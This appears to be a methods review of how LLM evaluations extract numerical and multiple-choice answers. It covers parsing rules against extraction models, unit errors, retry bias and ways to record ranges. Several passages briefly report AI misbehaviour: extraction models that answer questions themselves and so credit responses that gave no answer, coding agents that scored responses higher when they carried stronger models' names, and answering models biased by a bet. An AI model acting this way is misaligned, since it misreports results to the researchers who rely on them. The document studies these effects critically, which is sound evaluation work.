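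If the extraction prompt doesn't say how to handle ranges, one extraction model might record 10-15 as 10 and another as 12.5. Returning UNKNOWN for a range keeps the extraction model from silently choosing a number, but it discards the answers in which the evaluated model expressed the most uncertainty. Researchers could instead, for example, record both ends. The loss should be small in the study by Betley and colleagues, because the question prompt twice instructed the model not to give a range.

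Even an explicit instruction about ranges can be unclear. In *ChatAD*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) evaluate models that analyse time series, and use a second model to extract forecasts that their pattern matching cannot parse. They instruct this second model to return an empty list if the answer contains "ranges or uncertainty without explicit numbers". A forecast of 10-15 is a range but contains explicit numbers, so the instruction can be read either way, and adding one example would make it clear.

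### The duration prompt that rejected plain numbers

One of the nine estimation questions in the study by Betley and colleagues asked how long, in days, all humans together spent looking through a window in 1800. The team wrote a separate extraction prompt for this question. The prompt described the response as a model's estimate of a duration and instructed the extraction model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning disabled, to convert the final estimate to whole days. Its examples included converting 2 weeks to 14, 6 months to 183 and 48 hours to 2.

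The conversion to days addressed the problem of mixed units. An answering model might give its total as 7 million years, which is 2,555,000,000 days. If the prompt didn't specify a unit, the extracted number would be 7,000,000, and the dataset would contain years and days in the same column.

However, the extraction prompt did not include the question or specify that the answer should be in days. Late in the project, the team discovered that the extraction model often returned UNKNOWN when an answer was only a number. The prompt required UNKNOWN if there was any ambiguity, and "2,555,000,000" could have been days, hours or years, so the model was arguably following its instructions.

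The affected answers were the ones that followed the requested format most closely. The question prompt asked for "just one number", but the extraction model could fail to extract an answer that was only a number, even though it would extract one from three paragraphs ending with "about 2.5 billion days". This is the best example in either study of an extraction model failing where a very simple parsing rule would have read the answer correctly.

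Betley and colleagues do not expect the fault to have affected their results substantially, and the design of the evaluation supports this. The window question is one of nine, so if the lost answers had changed its bias score by 0.3, the average over all nine would have changed by about 0.03. The result for the window question alone is less reliable. An answering model that usually replied with a bare number would have had few usable answers, and the threshold for the bet was also calculated from the remaining answers. The number of UNKNOWN replies for each model and question would show how much this mattered.

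Adding one sentence to the prompt would probably have prevented the failure: "The question asked for a number of days, so treat a number without a unit as days." Reading 20 or 30 raw responses marked UNKNOWN before the full run would probably have shown that the prompt needed it.

Prompts adapted from another task carry a similar risk. Sun and colleagues use almost the same extraction prompt for forecasting and for filling gaps in an existing series. In both versions, the extraction model has to look for "predicted future time-series values", although the missing values in the second task don't have to be in the future. A model that followed this instruction literally could return an empty list even when the answer is complete.

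### What the extraction model should see

The window question shows why an extraction model needs to know the unit and quantity the question asked for. The easiest way to supply both is to include the question in its prompt. Yu and colleagues do this. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) do too in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sending each question and response together to GPT-4o-mini. However, the extraction model may then answer the question itself. Telling it to copy the answer even if it is wrong should help, and checking the extracted answer against the original text helps more.

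Betley and colleagues had a good reason not to show the extraction model the question, though it may not have been their motive. The question mentioned the bet, which biased Claude models more than most, and the extraction model was also a Claude model. If it had seen the bet, it might have resolved unclear responses in favor of the good cause, and the results would then have reflected both models' values. A neutral description of the quantity and unit would prevent the bare-number failure without revealing the bet. Some risk of bias would remain, because some responses mention the bet.

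The researchers took a similar precaution elsewhere in the study. Before a model classified whether the reasoning contained any admission of influence from the threshold, they replaced every number in the text with X. The classifier therefore had to rely on the answering model's statements and could not infer the influence from the estimates.

Researchers should probably also remove the answering model's name. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents gave higher scores to responses labeled with the names of more capable models, even though one model had written all of them. Favoritism has less opportunity to affect number extraction than scoring, but removing the name is easy.

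The extraction model should not see the reference answer either. If the answering model calculates 1,200 and later replaces it with 1,800, an extraction model that has been shown the correct answer of 1,200 may return the earlier number. The answering model would then get credit for an answer it had replaced.

It is harder to decide whether to include the answering model's reasoning, because reasoning is full of provisional numbers. In one example from Betley and colleagues, the summarised reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 moves from 54 million giraffe spots to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, which is the answer the model gives the user. An extraction model that reads the reasoning has five candidates to choose from, instead of the one in the response.

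To measure how much the choice of text can matter, Abaskohi and colleagues ran four models with reasoning on the random-draw problems and compared numbers from the final answers with numbers from the reasoning. The table gives the share of problems on which 20 values passed the test against the true distribution.

| Model | Numbers from final answers | Numbers from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 83.67% | 49.50% |
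| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.13% | 52.51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.21% | 57.29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.09% | 47.49% |

The same models produce very different results depending on whether the numbers come from their reasoning or their final answers, and the order of the models changes too. Qwen3.5-35B usually settled on the same number in its final answers but considered a wider set while reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the method, since one piece of reasoning can contain several values while a final answer supplies one. Even so, a pipeline that gives the extraction model the reasoning of only some answering models could create differences of this size by accident. For a study of what models tell their users, the response alone is the right text to extract from.

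### Whether the rule or the model decides

Many pipelines use both a parsing rule and an extraction model, so they need an order of precedence. MedVision always keeps the rule's answer and uses the extraction model, Gemma, only where the rule found none. A misreading by Gemma therefore cannot change the published values. Gemma still reads every response, and the pipeline reports how often it agrees with the rule. This lets the team check reliability on hundreds of thousands of responses, although mostly on the easy ones.

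Wang and colleagues combined parsing rules with GPT-4o-mini in both orders. They asked models the same benchmark questions through APIs and through chatbot websites, and compared the scores. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, they applied a rule first and used GPT-4o-mini only for responses the rule could not parse. On most of the other benchmarks, including GSM8K, they used GPT-4o-mini's answer and fell back on a rule only if the model returned nothing or NONE. The full pipeline obtained a valid score for 101,977 of 102,048 responses (99.9%).

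The extraction model replies NONE when a response gives no clear final number, for example because the answering model asked for clarification. Letting a rule take over after NONE seems like a mistake for numerical answers. The rule may pick up a number repeated from the question and record it as the answer, which hides the abstention and raises the extraction rate. A rule should take over only when the extraction model failed to reply, or when the rule's pattern is so specific that a match is good evidence that the abstention was wrong.

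There is little sign that this harmed the study. One of the researchers reviewed 1,280 responses and agreed with the pipeline on 98.7% of them, including all 88 from GSM8K. For every benchmark except one with free-text answers, the review covered only responses that the pipeline had marked wrong or could not read, so it could not have caught responses on those benchmarks that were marked correct because a stray number happened to match the answer.

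Whether the rule or the extraction model should take precedence depends on how specific the rule is. A number found between the tags that the prompt requested is strong evidence of a final answer, so there is little reason to let a model override it. If the rule simply takes the last number in the response, the match is weak evidence, and giving it precedence would prevent the extraction model from being used on many of the responses where it could help.

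A specific rule would also have handled the window question correctly. If a response is a single number, code could record it in the unit the question requested. The extraction model would receive only the other responses, which contain words to interpret.

### Asking again

If neither the rule nor the extraction model finds an answer, a researcher can ask the answering model again. Abaskohi and colleagues resend the same prompt up to five times, then skip that run if there is still no answer.

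A retry is different from rereading. Rereading takes another look at the same response, whereas a retry replaces the response with a new one, so the dataset loses whatever the original contained. Some models needed many more replacements than others:

| Model | Calls with a retry, text and code tasks | Calls with a retry, real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury-2 | 13.56% | 14.60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.91% | 0.90% |
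| Qwen3-32B | 0.05% | 9.90% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.94% | 68.60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14% | 0.00% |

Abaskohi and colleagues attribute the high rates for Mercury-2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on text and code tasks to how these models format their answers, since both are capable. If that is right, a better extraction prompt might have recovered many of those values from the original responses without another call.

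The team also discards values that the target distribution could not produce, such as a negative count, and asks for another. They argue that retries do not bias the results because only valid values enter the calculation. But a model can clearly state an impossible value, and the extraction step can read it correctly. If a model gives an impossible value in one reply out of ten, the dataset will contain none of those values, so the recorded answer distribution will look better than the real one. Retries are easier to defend for empty or unreadable responses than for legible wrong answers.

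## How extraction models fail, and whether the failures are random

Defenders of extraction models can point to low error rates. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, reports 98–99% accuracy for its extraction step. Most comparisons would still hold if the remaining errors were spread evenly across models and conditions and made numbers too high as often as too low. Critics reply that the errors are systematic, because the same kinds of response go wrong every time and some models write many more of those responses than others.

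### Six kinds of failure

An extraction model could make these invented errors on the bench response, whose stated answer is 1,800 minutes, or on a similar one.

| Failure | Recorded value | What the extraction model did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number chosen | 2,400 | Took the top of the range, 40 hours |
| Revision missed | 1,200 | Took the total from before the paint stripping |
| Unit or magnitude misread | 30 | Copied the hours into a column of minutes |
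| Answer computed or corrected | 1,680 | Allowed ten minutes of stripping per bench and did the sum itself |
| Number supplied where none was stated | 900 | Read a response that declined to estimate, and took last year's figure, which the response mentioned in passing |
| Needless abstention | UNKNOWN | Treated the closing range as ambiguity |

The last failure leaves a missing value in the dataset, but the other five each leave a number, and only the 30 would look odd in a list of estimates.

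*LogicSkills* reports a case in which the answering model changed part of its answer midway through a response and the extraction model kept the old version. This was one of five extracted answers that GPT-4o flagged as possibly unfaithful after comparing each extracted answer with the original response. A human then reviewed all five. Most of the other four came from responses that contradicted themselves, and the reviewer found those extracted answers reasonable.

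Instructions can reduce missed revisions, but the extraction model still has to distinguish a correction from a list of answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), which extracts names and places instead of numbers, tells its extraction model to keep the first valid answer if the response lists several, and the final one if the response corrects itself. A response such as "1,200 minutes, maybe 1,800" could be either.

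Needless abstention can also be systematic, as with the bare numbers that the extraction model used by Betley and colleagues often rejected.

### Extraction models against human readers

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods with human readers on multiple-choice questions. The researchers sampled 1,000 responses from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of prompt. Four annotators each read 400 of the responses, including 200 that all four read. They labelled each response with a letter from A to D or "no valid answer", which covered refusals, irrelevant text, and responses that were cut off too early or contradicted themselves.

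The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two extraction models are versions of xFinder, which Yu and colleagues trained for this task.

| Prompt | Parsing rule | xFinder, 8 billion | xFinder, 0.5 billion | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
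| Worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| No format instruction | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 97.0 |

With a fixed format or worked examples, the extraction models were barely better than the rule. They helped most on free text, where they also made most of their errors. When the answering models reasoned first, humans still agreed almost perfectly, so the responses were usually readable, but the larger xFinder fell 7.3 points short of the humans. A study of whether reasoning helps would therefore have more extraction error in the responses with reasoning than in those without it.

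Most of the disagreements had the same cause. xFinder recorded a letter where the humans had marked the response as having no valid answer.

### When the response has no single answer

Molfese and colleagues tested this weakness with two sets of 1,000 difficult responses, which they checked by hand. For the first set, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept the reasoning of a real response but replaced the final answer with one that contradicted that reasoning. For the second, it argued for several options in turn. The correct output for every response in both sets was "no valid answer".

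| Extraction model | Flagged contradictory reasoning | Flagged several answers |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The low figure in the first column partly reflects a disagreement about what to record when a response's reasoning contradicts its stated answer. In one of the study's examples, the response says that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ends with "Answer: B. Africa". Many careful readers would record B because it is the stated answer. The result in the second column is harder to excuse. A response that says A, B, C and D are each correct has no single stated answer, but the larger model still recorded one about nine times in ten.

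Molfese and colleagues also suspected that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. They wrote three prompts that produced text with no single answer, then counted how often each xFinder model returned a letter anyway and how often it was correct. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions, the larger model returned a letter in 15.3% to 58.9% of cases, depending on the prompt. Between 68% and 75% of those letters were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The smaller model returned a letter in up to 96.9% of cases, but only 23.1% of the letters it returned with that prompt were correct.

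The two models therefore distort a score differently. The small one seems to have guessed, which adds noise. The large one seems to have solved many of the questions, so a response with no answer could get credit for the extraction model's work. A more capable extraction model could make this problem worse, unless it is also better at following an instruction to copy.

All of these results concern multiple-choice letters. Some should carry over to numbers, since an extraction model that sees a word problem can solve it as easily as it can choose an option. An estimation question has no correct answer for the extraction model to supply, so it would supply its own estimate instead. If the same extraction model reads every response, its estimates would make different answering models look more alike than they are.

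Kappa counts every mismatch equally, which suits multiple-choice letters because B is no further from C than from D. It suits numbers less well, because recording 1,750 instead of 1,800 hardly affects an average, while recording 18,000 could dominate it. An agreement rate for numbers therefore needs to come with the sizes of the errors. Numbers are easier to verify, though, because code can check whether a number such as 1,800 appears in the response. The same check is much weaker for a letter such as A.

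The percentages probably don't describe current systems. The answering models were small, and small models contradict themselves more often. The extraction models date from 2024. Newer models still make the same kinds of errors, though.

### Empty cells and plausible values

Some of the best recent evidence comes from data extraction, in which a model reads human-written documents rather than another model's answers. In November 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus extract 76 fields, such as vibration levels and the order of the tests, from Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels (*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, 2026). The team also wrote parsing rules for the same records, then changed the records' layout and wording to see what would fail.

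In the table, precision is the share of returned facts that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct facts that the method returned.

| Version of the records | Rules: precision, recall | DeepSeek: precision, recall | Qwen-plus: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the rules expected | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99.1%, 99.6% |
| New layout | 100%, 6.7% | 100%, 100% | 97.8%, 100% |
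| New units and wording | 98.5%, 90.6% | 100%, 98.2% | 99.1%, 99.6% |

On a new layout, the rules found almost no values, though the few they returned were correct. That failure was obvious. Qwen-plus found every value but also returned a few wrong ones, which looked like the rest.

In one of these errors, Qwen-plus supplied a number that the records did not state. The records give 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity) as the limit for the panels' response and mention emergency stops, but they don't state the threshold that triggers one. Qwen-plus entered 65 g as that threshold, whereas the measurement files show stop thresholds of 81.83 g and 129.69 g. Wu and colleagues call Qwen-plus's reading plausible and count it as an error because their instructions allowed only explicit statements.

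In one run, Qwen-plus also copied accelerations recorded in metres per second squared but labelled them g, which made every level 9.81 times too high. Levels of 2 g and 8 g became 19.6 g and 78.5 g. If the later calculation had used those values, engineers would have weakened the test vibration over about 24% more bandwidth than the correct values called for.

The team fed 20 sets of extracted values into the calculation without checking them. Sixteen gave exactly the right result, three differed only by rounding, and one was wrong because of the 9.81. This supports the defenders' view that errors that matter are rare, but the one error was large.

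The contrast between rules and models holds only for strict rules like these, because a cascade of rules that ends by taking the last number would have filled many of the empty fields. Even the strict rules returned a few wrong values after the units changed.

### Conversions applied twice or not at all

Another data-extraction project found much larger unit errors. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, use models to read limits on dark matter from physics papers, mostly from graphs. For the same limit, one paper may plot the strength of an interaction, another its square, and a third a decay rate.

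In the first version of their pipeline, both the model and the later code could convert values. For a paper that plotted a squared quantity, sometimes both took the square root and sometimes neither did. The result could be wrong by a factor of about 100 million, even though the model had read the graph correctly. On the bench question, the same fault would convert 30 hours to minutes twice, giving 108,000, or not at all, giving 30.

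Yuan and Ramanathan fixed this by having the model name the quantity and return the plotted values unchanged, so that only the code converts them. The result for the paper with the squared quantity then came within about 10% of the reference. The model still sometimes converted values and labelled them as unconverted, so the code also checks whether their size fits the label. This check prevented a millionfold error in one case.

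Having a model convert values can still be reasonable. The project now prefers an agent based on Claude Fable 5, which can run code, converts values itself and checks its results against the paper. It matched the reference curve closely in 52.6% of comparisons, against 20.9% for the fixed pipeline with the same model. For one paper, the pipeline stated the right equation but left the values unconverted, while the agent applied the equation. The comparison covers two whole workflows, so it can't show how much the conversions contributed to the difference. The safer lesson is that exactly one step should be responsible for conversion, and that something should check the result.

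### Whether the same error comes back

Some extraction errors are random, and a second reading would often remove them. When Wu and colleagues repeated identical requests, Qwen-plus gave different answers about the order in which engineers had tested one panel. MedVision's extraction model similarly varied between runs.

The 65 g threshold was a consistent error rather than a random one. Qwen-plus entered it for all five versions of the records, and when it later reviewed DeepSeek's output, it objected in three cases that the threshold was missing. Asking Qwen-plus again would have confirmed the error. DeepSeek caught five of Qwen-plus's seven known errors and raised no false alarms, but seven errors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

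Yuan and Ramanathan tested repetition more directly, by combining three readings of each of 30 papers. They chose papers with difficult graphs, where they expected repetition to help most. Combining the readings brought the results less than 1% closer to the reference, at three times the cost. The test was small and can't rule out a slight benefit, but it suggests that most of the error came from misreadings that the same model tends to repeat.

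Missing values can cluster too. Wu and colleagues had their models support each value with an exact quotation, and deleted values whose quotations failed a check. The check deleted 61 values, but 53 of them were correct, and these usually failed because the model had shortened the quotation or left part of it out. Three of the ten combinations of model and document version accounted for 46 of these correct values. An overall deletion rate would hide that most combinations lost almost no correct values.

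### Shorter answers that seemed more accurate

An extraction error that is more common in one condition than another can create a false difference between them. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) came close to reporting such a difference. It tested whether models can save money by answering in telegraphic language, without articles or prepositions. It extracted the answers with parsing rules rather than a model, but the same reasoning applies to both.

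On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, several models seemed to improve when they wrote less. The gains below are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Accuracy, full sentences | Accuracy, telegraphic | Gain in accuracy | Gain in answers parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.5% | 71.9% | 35.3 points | 38.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 85.1% | 13.9 points | 16.8 points |
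| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.9% | 66.6% | 3.7 points | 14.1 points |

The rules had found an answer in only 49% of Gemma's full-sentence responses, against 88% of its telegraphic ones. Adeyemi and colleagues counted a response without a parsed answer as wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{share parsed} \times \text{accuracy among parsed answers}$$

For Gemma, accuracy among parsed answers was about 74% with full sentences and 82% with telegraphic ones. The gain is therefore 8 points instead of 35, and even this figure is uncertain because the parsed answers may have been to easier questions.

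Gemma's accuracy with full sentences could be anywhere from 36.5%, if all the unparsed responses were wrong, to about 87%, if all were right. The same calculation for telegraphic answers gives 72% to 84%, which lies inside the first range. So even if every parsed answer was read correctly, we can't tell from these scores whether telegraphic language made Gemma more or less accurate.

In the Qwen row, the rules parsed 14.1 points more of the model's telegraphic answers, but accuracy rose by only 3.7 points. Either most of the newly parsed answers were wrong, or the model did worse on questions whose answers the rules could already parse.

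An extraction model might not have solved this. Full-sentence responses had a limit of 400 tokens, and some may have reached it before stating an answer, leaving nothing to extract.

Adeyemi and colleagues responded by withholding any claim that compressed answers beat unconstrained ones unless they could parse at least 95% of the unconstrained answers. Of their 80 combinations of model, benchmark and condition, 45 fell below that threshold. The worst was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a common-sense test, when the prompt did not specify an answer format. The parsing rules worked on 3.7% of its answers, and its accuracy seemed to rise from 1% to 6% when the researchers removed words from the questions.

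The rule is easy to apply and catches the large artefacts, but it still allows differences of up to five points that could come from parsing alone. It also applies only to gains, although a parser that fails more often on compressed answers would produce a false loss. A stricter version would require that the parse rates be high in both conditions and differ by much less than the effect.

### Failures that follow the model and the question

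Parsing rates also vary with question difficulty. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report results for 18 models from six families on both ARC-Easy (school science questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Their parsing rule failed more often on GPQA for 17 of the 18 models. For Apertus 70B, the failure rate was 0.1% on ARC-Easy and 21.2% on GPQA. The exception was the smallest EuroLLM model, for which parsing failed on 98.7% of ARC-Easy questions, compared with none for the next larger EuroLLM model.

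Whether extraction failures are random matters for how a study treats missing values. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses and found that its parser succeeded on 98.7%. Of the failures, 47% gave several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were broken output such as endless repetition. The study attributes these failures to the models and excludes the responses from its accuracy calculation. But contradictory answers probably indicate that the question was hard for the model, so excluding them removes likely mistakes and raises the score. *CAVEWOMAN* would count the same responses as wrong, which would lower the score.

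Parsing failures can be clearly non-random but too rare to matter, as in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026). Only 9 of its 240 runs had a failure rate above 5%, and these came mostly from two medical models on non-English data and a small Llama model on Chinese data. Switching between skipping the failures and replacing them with random answers changed the main score by less than half a point for all 15 models. This compares two ways of handling the failures and doesn't reveal what the failed responses contained.

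Extraction that includes a language model can also be more accurate on some benchmarks than on others. In the review by Wang and colleagues, overall agreement was 98.7%. Agreement was 100% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, so a researcher who checked only those would have found no errors. It was 96.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which accounted for 10 of the 17 disagreements.

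### Rereading only the wrong answers

Some evaluations introduce uneven error by giving only some responses a second reading. On school mathematics problems, *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) and *From Next-Token to Mathematics* both used Llama 3 70B to reread only the responses initially marked wrong.

This can only raise a score. If the rule marks a share $S$ of responses correct, and rereading changes a share $r$ of the others from wrong to correct, the new score is

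$$S' = S + (1 - S)\,r$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, the score can't fall. Rereading corrects cases where the rule missed a correct answer, as intended, but not cases where the rule accidentally found the correct number in a wrong response, because those responses aren't reread. It also gives each wrong response that is reread a second chance to match by mistake.

When the extraction model mistakenly accepts incorrect responses, weaker models benefit more because they have more incorrect responses. If it accepts 2% of them, a model that scored 50% gains 1 point, while one that scored 90% gains 0.2 points. A model that often ignores the required format also has more responses reread, which creates more chances for these mistakes.

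Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the step can only raise measured accuracy, but reply that false positives were negligible and that rereading recovered many correct answers, especially for DeepSeek models, which often ignored the format. This seems reasonable for simple misreadings, since a wrongly chosen number will rarely equal the correct one. It is less convincing if the extraction model solves the problem itself. Llama 3 70B answered 85% of these problems correctly when tested on them, so if it had sometimes calculated instead of copying, most of the resulting errors would have counted as correct answers. The team noticed few false positives, which suggests that this was rare, but did not report a rate.

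MedVision's procedure is safer because it uses the extraction model wherever the rule found nothing, whether or not the answer was right. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, a parser and a language model each judged every answer, and people reviewed every case where the two disagreed (fewer than 1%). A wrongly accepted answer was as likely to be reviewed as a wrongly rejected one, provided the two methods did not make the same mistake.

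Estimation studies have no correct answers to compare extractions against, but researchers can make the same mistake by rereading only the values that surprise them. If they check implausibly low counts of giraffe spots but not the plausible ones, misreadings near the expected answer will stay in the data.

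## What to record when the answer is a range

A response that ends with "10-15" contains no single number for even a careful human reader to extract, so the researcher has to decide what to record. Suppose a researcher asks a model five times how many days it takes to renovate a small kitchen, and the replies are 12, 15, 10-20, 14 and 10-40. The standard deviation is about 1.5 days if the extraction step drops the two ranges, and about 11.5 days if it records the upper end of each.

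### What a range can mean

The reply 10-40 might be a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the right number. Its width depends on the confidence level, which a bare range doesn't include. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* describes an experiment that presented an unemployment estimate of 1,484,000 with ranges of different widths. The range was 1,448,500 to 1,519,500 at 68% confidence and 1,342,000 to 1,626,000 at 99.99%. The second range is four times as wide, although both express the same knowledge.

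The range might instead describe natural variation, with some kitchens taking 10 days and others 40. Learning more about kitchens in general would not narrow this range. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asks models about quantities such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes. Individual weights might run from 50 to 150 kg even if the average is known to within a few kilograms, so the prompts ask for uncertainty about the average, "not the variation across individual observations".

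Third, the range may cover two scenarios, such as 10 days if the plumbing is sound and 40 if it needs replacing. The midpoint, 25 days, would describe neither. Finally, the range may be a polite way to avoid giving an estimate, as in "anywhere from 10 to 40 days, so get a quote".

People disagree about how to read a range. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study by Dieckmann and colleagues in which readers split fairly evenly between treating all values in a range as equally likely and treating the central ones as more likely, while a few thought the extremes were more likely. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews an older study of cancer risk in which about half of the respondents took the highest number as the correct one, even though the text gave a much lower figure as the most likely.

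An extraction model can often tell from the surrounding sentences which meaning applies. It could record the lower end, the upper end, any best guess and the kind of range, which could be "unclear". The best guess needs its own field because many responses give both a number and a range, such as the bench response, which gives 30 hours and a margin of 25 to 40. Survey respondents also do this. Ekström (2010), in *Nonparametric estimation for classic and interval open-ended data in contingent valuation*, analysed a question that let people state what they would pay for a policy as an exact amount or a range, and a rather large proportion gave both.

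### Seven ways to record the same five replies

The table shows what happens to the kitchen replies under five policies and two parsing mistakes. The standard deviations are sample standard deviations, which divide the sum of the squared distances from the mean by one less than the number of values.

| Treatment of ranges | Recorded values | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
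| Drop them | 12, 15, 14 | 13.7 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 12, 15, 15, 14, 25 | 16.2 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Geometric midpoint | 12, 15, 14.1, 14, 20 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 3.0 |
| Lower end | 12, 15, 10, 14, 10 | 12.2 | 12 | 2.3 |
| Upper end | 12, 15, 20, 14, 40 | 20.2 | 15 | 11.5 |
| Hyphen read as a minus sign | 12, 15, −20, 14, −40 | −3.8 | 12 | 25.0 |
| Ends run together | 12, 15, 1020, 14, 1040 | 420.2 | 15 | 556.7 |

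The minus signs appear when a rule takes the last number and allows it to have a sign, because the hyphen in "10-20" then counts as a minus sign on the 20. The run-together values appear when code deletes every character that isn't a digit, which turns "10-20" into 1020. A negative number of days is easy to notice, but 1020 could look like a real estimate if the question were about the number of spots on a giraffe.

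Researchers can also adopt a policy without meaning to. A script by Jhang takes the number that follows the word "estimate" and a colon or equals sign. If a model wrote "estimate: 10-40", the script would record 10, the lower end. A rule that takes the last number and ignores signs would record 40.

The median stays between 12 and 15 under every treatment, including the two mistakes, because most replies are single numbers. It would depend more on the treatment if most replies were ranges, and it does not measure spread.

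No published study appears to have rescored the same language-model responses under several range policies and measured the difference. The case for each policy therefore rests on arithmetic, survey research and a few related experiments. Anyone with saved responses could easily do the rescoring.

### Dropping ranges or asking again

One advantage of abstaining on ranges is that the dataset never contains a number the answering model didn't give. Betley and colleagues use this policy, and the extraction prompt in *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) also requires UNKNOWN unless the response clearly provides one final number. Abstaining works well when ranges are rare, or when they really are refusals to give a single number.

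If models give ranges when they are unsure, dropping the ranges leaves only the confident answers, which probably vary less than the full set would. Suppose the researcher repeats the kitchen question with a prompt that forbids ranges, and the model answers 12, 15, 14, 14 and 20. Those answers have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3.0, compared with 13.7 and 1.5 for the original prompt with its ranges dropped. The new prompt would appear to have doubled the spread, though it may only have turned two missing answers into numbers.

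*Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) gives the same warning about measurements that are missing for a systematic reason. It suggests recording each missing value as the widest possible interval, such as zero to infinity for a quantity that can't be negative. The analysis then at least shows how much the missing answers could matter. For a probability, the interval would be only 0 to 1, so it could still be informative.

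Whether asking the answering model again avoids the loss depends on how the researcher asks. Resending the original prompt until the model gives a single number has the same bias as dropping the ranges, because it replaces them with more answers from the runs that produced a single number. It also makes the bias harder to notice, since the dataset ends up with five values and no UNKNOWNs.

A better method is to continue the conversation with the evaluated model and ask, "Which single number best represents your estimate?" The model answers with its original response in context, and its reply may show that 10-40 meant about 14. This requires one extra call for each range. The new number might still be a midpoint calculated on request, so the dataset should mark it as a follow-up answer and keep the range beside it.

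### Replacing a range with one number

Recording the arithmetic midpoint of the range, $(a+b)/2$, avoids discarding replies and is easy to explain. It suits a narrow range around a central estimate, where errors of the same size in either direction are about equally likely. It works badly for ranges that span orders of magnitude. If a model estimates that a giraffe has 1 million to 100 million spots, the midpoint is 50.5 million. Lowering the bottom of the range to 10,000 would only reduce the midpoint to about 50 million, because it depends almost entirely on the upper end.

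The geometric midpoint, $\sqrt{ab}$, is the same factor away from both ends of the range. For 10-40 it is 20, which is twice the lower end and half the upper one. For 1 million to 100 million it is 10 million. This suits estimation questions on which models are often wrong by a factor of ten or more. But it is zero whenever the lower end is zero, and it gives inconsistent results for probabilities. If a model gives an event a 20-80% chance of happening, the chance of it not happening is also 20-80%. The geometric midpoint of each range is 40%, so the two add up to 80% instead of 100%. The arithmetic midpoint gives 50% for each.

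Both midpoints discard the width of the range. An arithmetic midpoint of 25 could come from 10-40, from 24-26 or from a plain answer of 25, and the dataset would not distinguish them. A model could therefore become much less certain under one condition without any change in the recorded values.

The closest experimental support for midpoints comes from a different setting. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) put intervals around the scores a language model gave to texts, and found that the midpoints were closer to human ratings than the model's raw scores were. However, a statistical method, conformal prediction, produced those intervals and the model did not state them, so the result doesn't show that the middle of "10-40" is a good guide to what a model would have answered.

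Recording one end of the range makes sense if the research question is about that end. For example, a study might use the upper figure to test whether models give cautious budgets, or the lower one to examine minimum safe distances. Recording one end is hard to defend as a general policy because it shifts every range in the same direction. In the kitchen example, the mean is 12.2 days using the lower ends and 20.2 days using the upper ends. If one model gives more ranges than another, this shift will look like a difference in their estimates.

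### Keeping both ends

Recording the two ends in separate columns preserves all of these options, since the researcher can calculate a midpoint later. It also allows conclusions that hold wherever in the range the answer lies. For the kitchen replies, the mean must be between 12.2 and 20.2 days and the median between 12 and 15.

The standard deviation is smallest, at 1.1, if both ranges stand for 13.7, the mean of the other three replies, and largest, at 12.3, if 10-20 stands for 10 and 10-40 stands for 40. Calculating it once with all the lower ends and once with all the upper ends therefore doesn't give its limits. The upper limit can also be hard to find when there are many replies. *Exact Bounds on Finite Populations of Interval Data*, by Ferson, Ginzburg and colleagues, gives a fast method for finding the smallest possible variance but proves that finding the largest is NP-hard in general,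 which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking every combination of ends takes four calculations for two ranges and about a trillion for 40. Some common cases are easier, such as ranges that don't overlap.

A study that only counts answers above a threshold can use many ranges as they are. If the threshold is 30 days, every value in 10-20 is below it. Only 10-40 is uncertain, so either 0% or 20% of the five replies exceed the threshold. The donation-bet study by Betley and colleagues bases its score on a count like this, so their extraction model could have kept any range that fell entirely on one side of the threshold. They would still have needed a rule for ranges to calculate the threshold itself.

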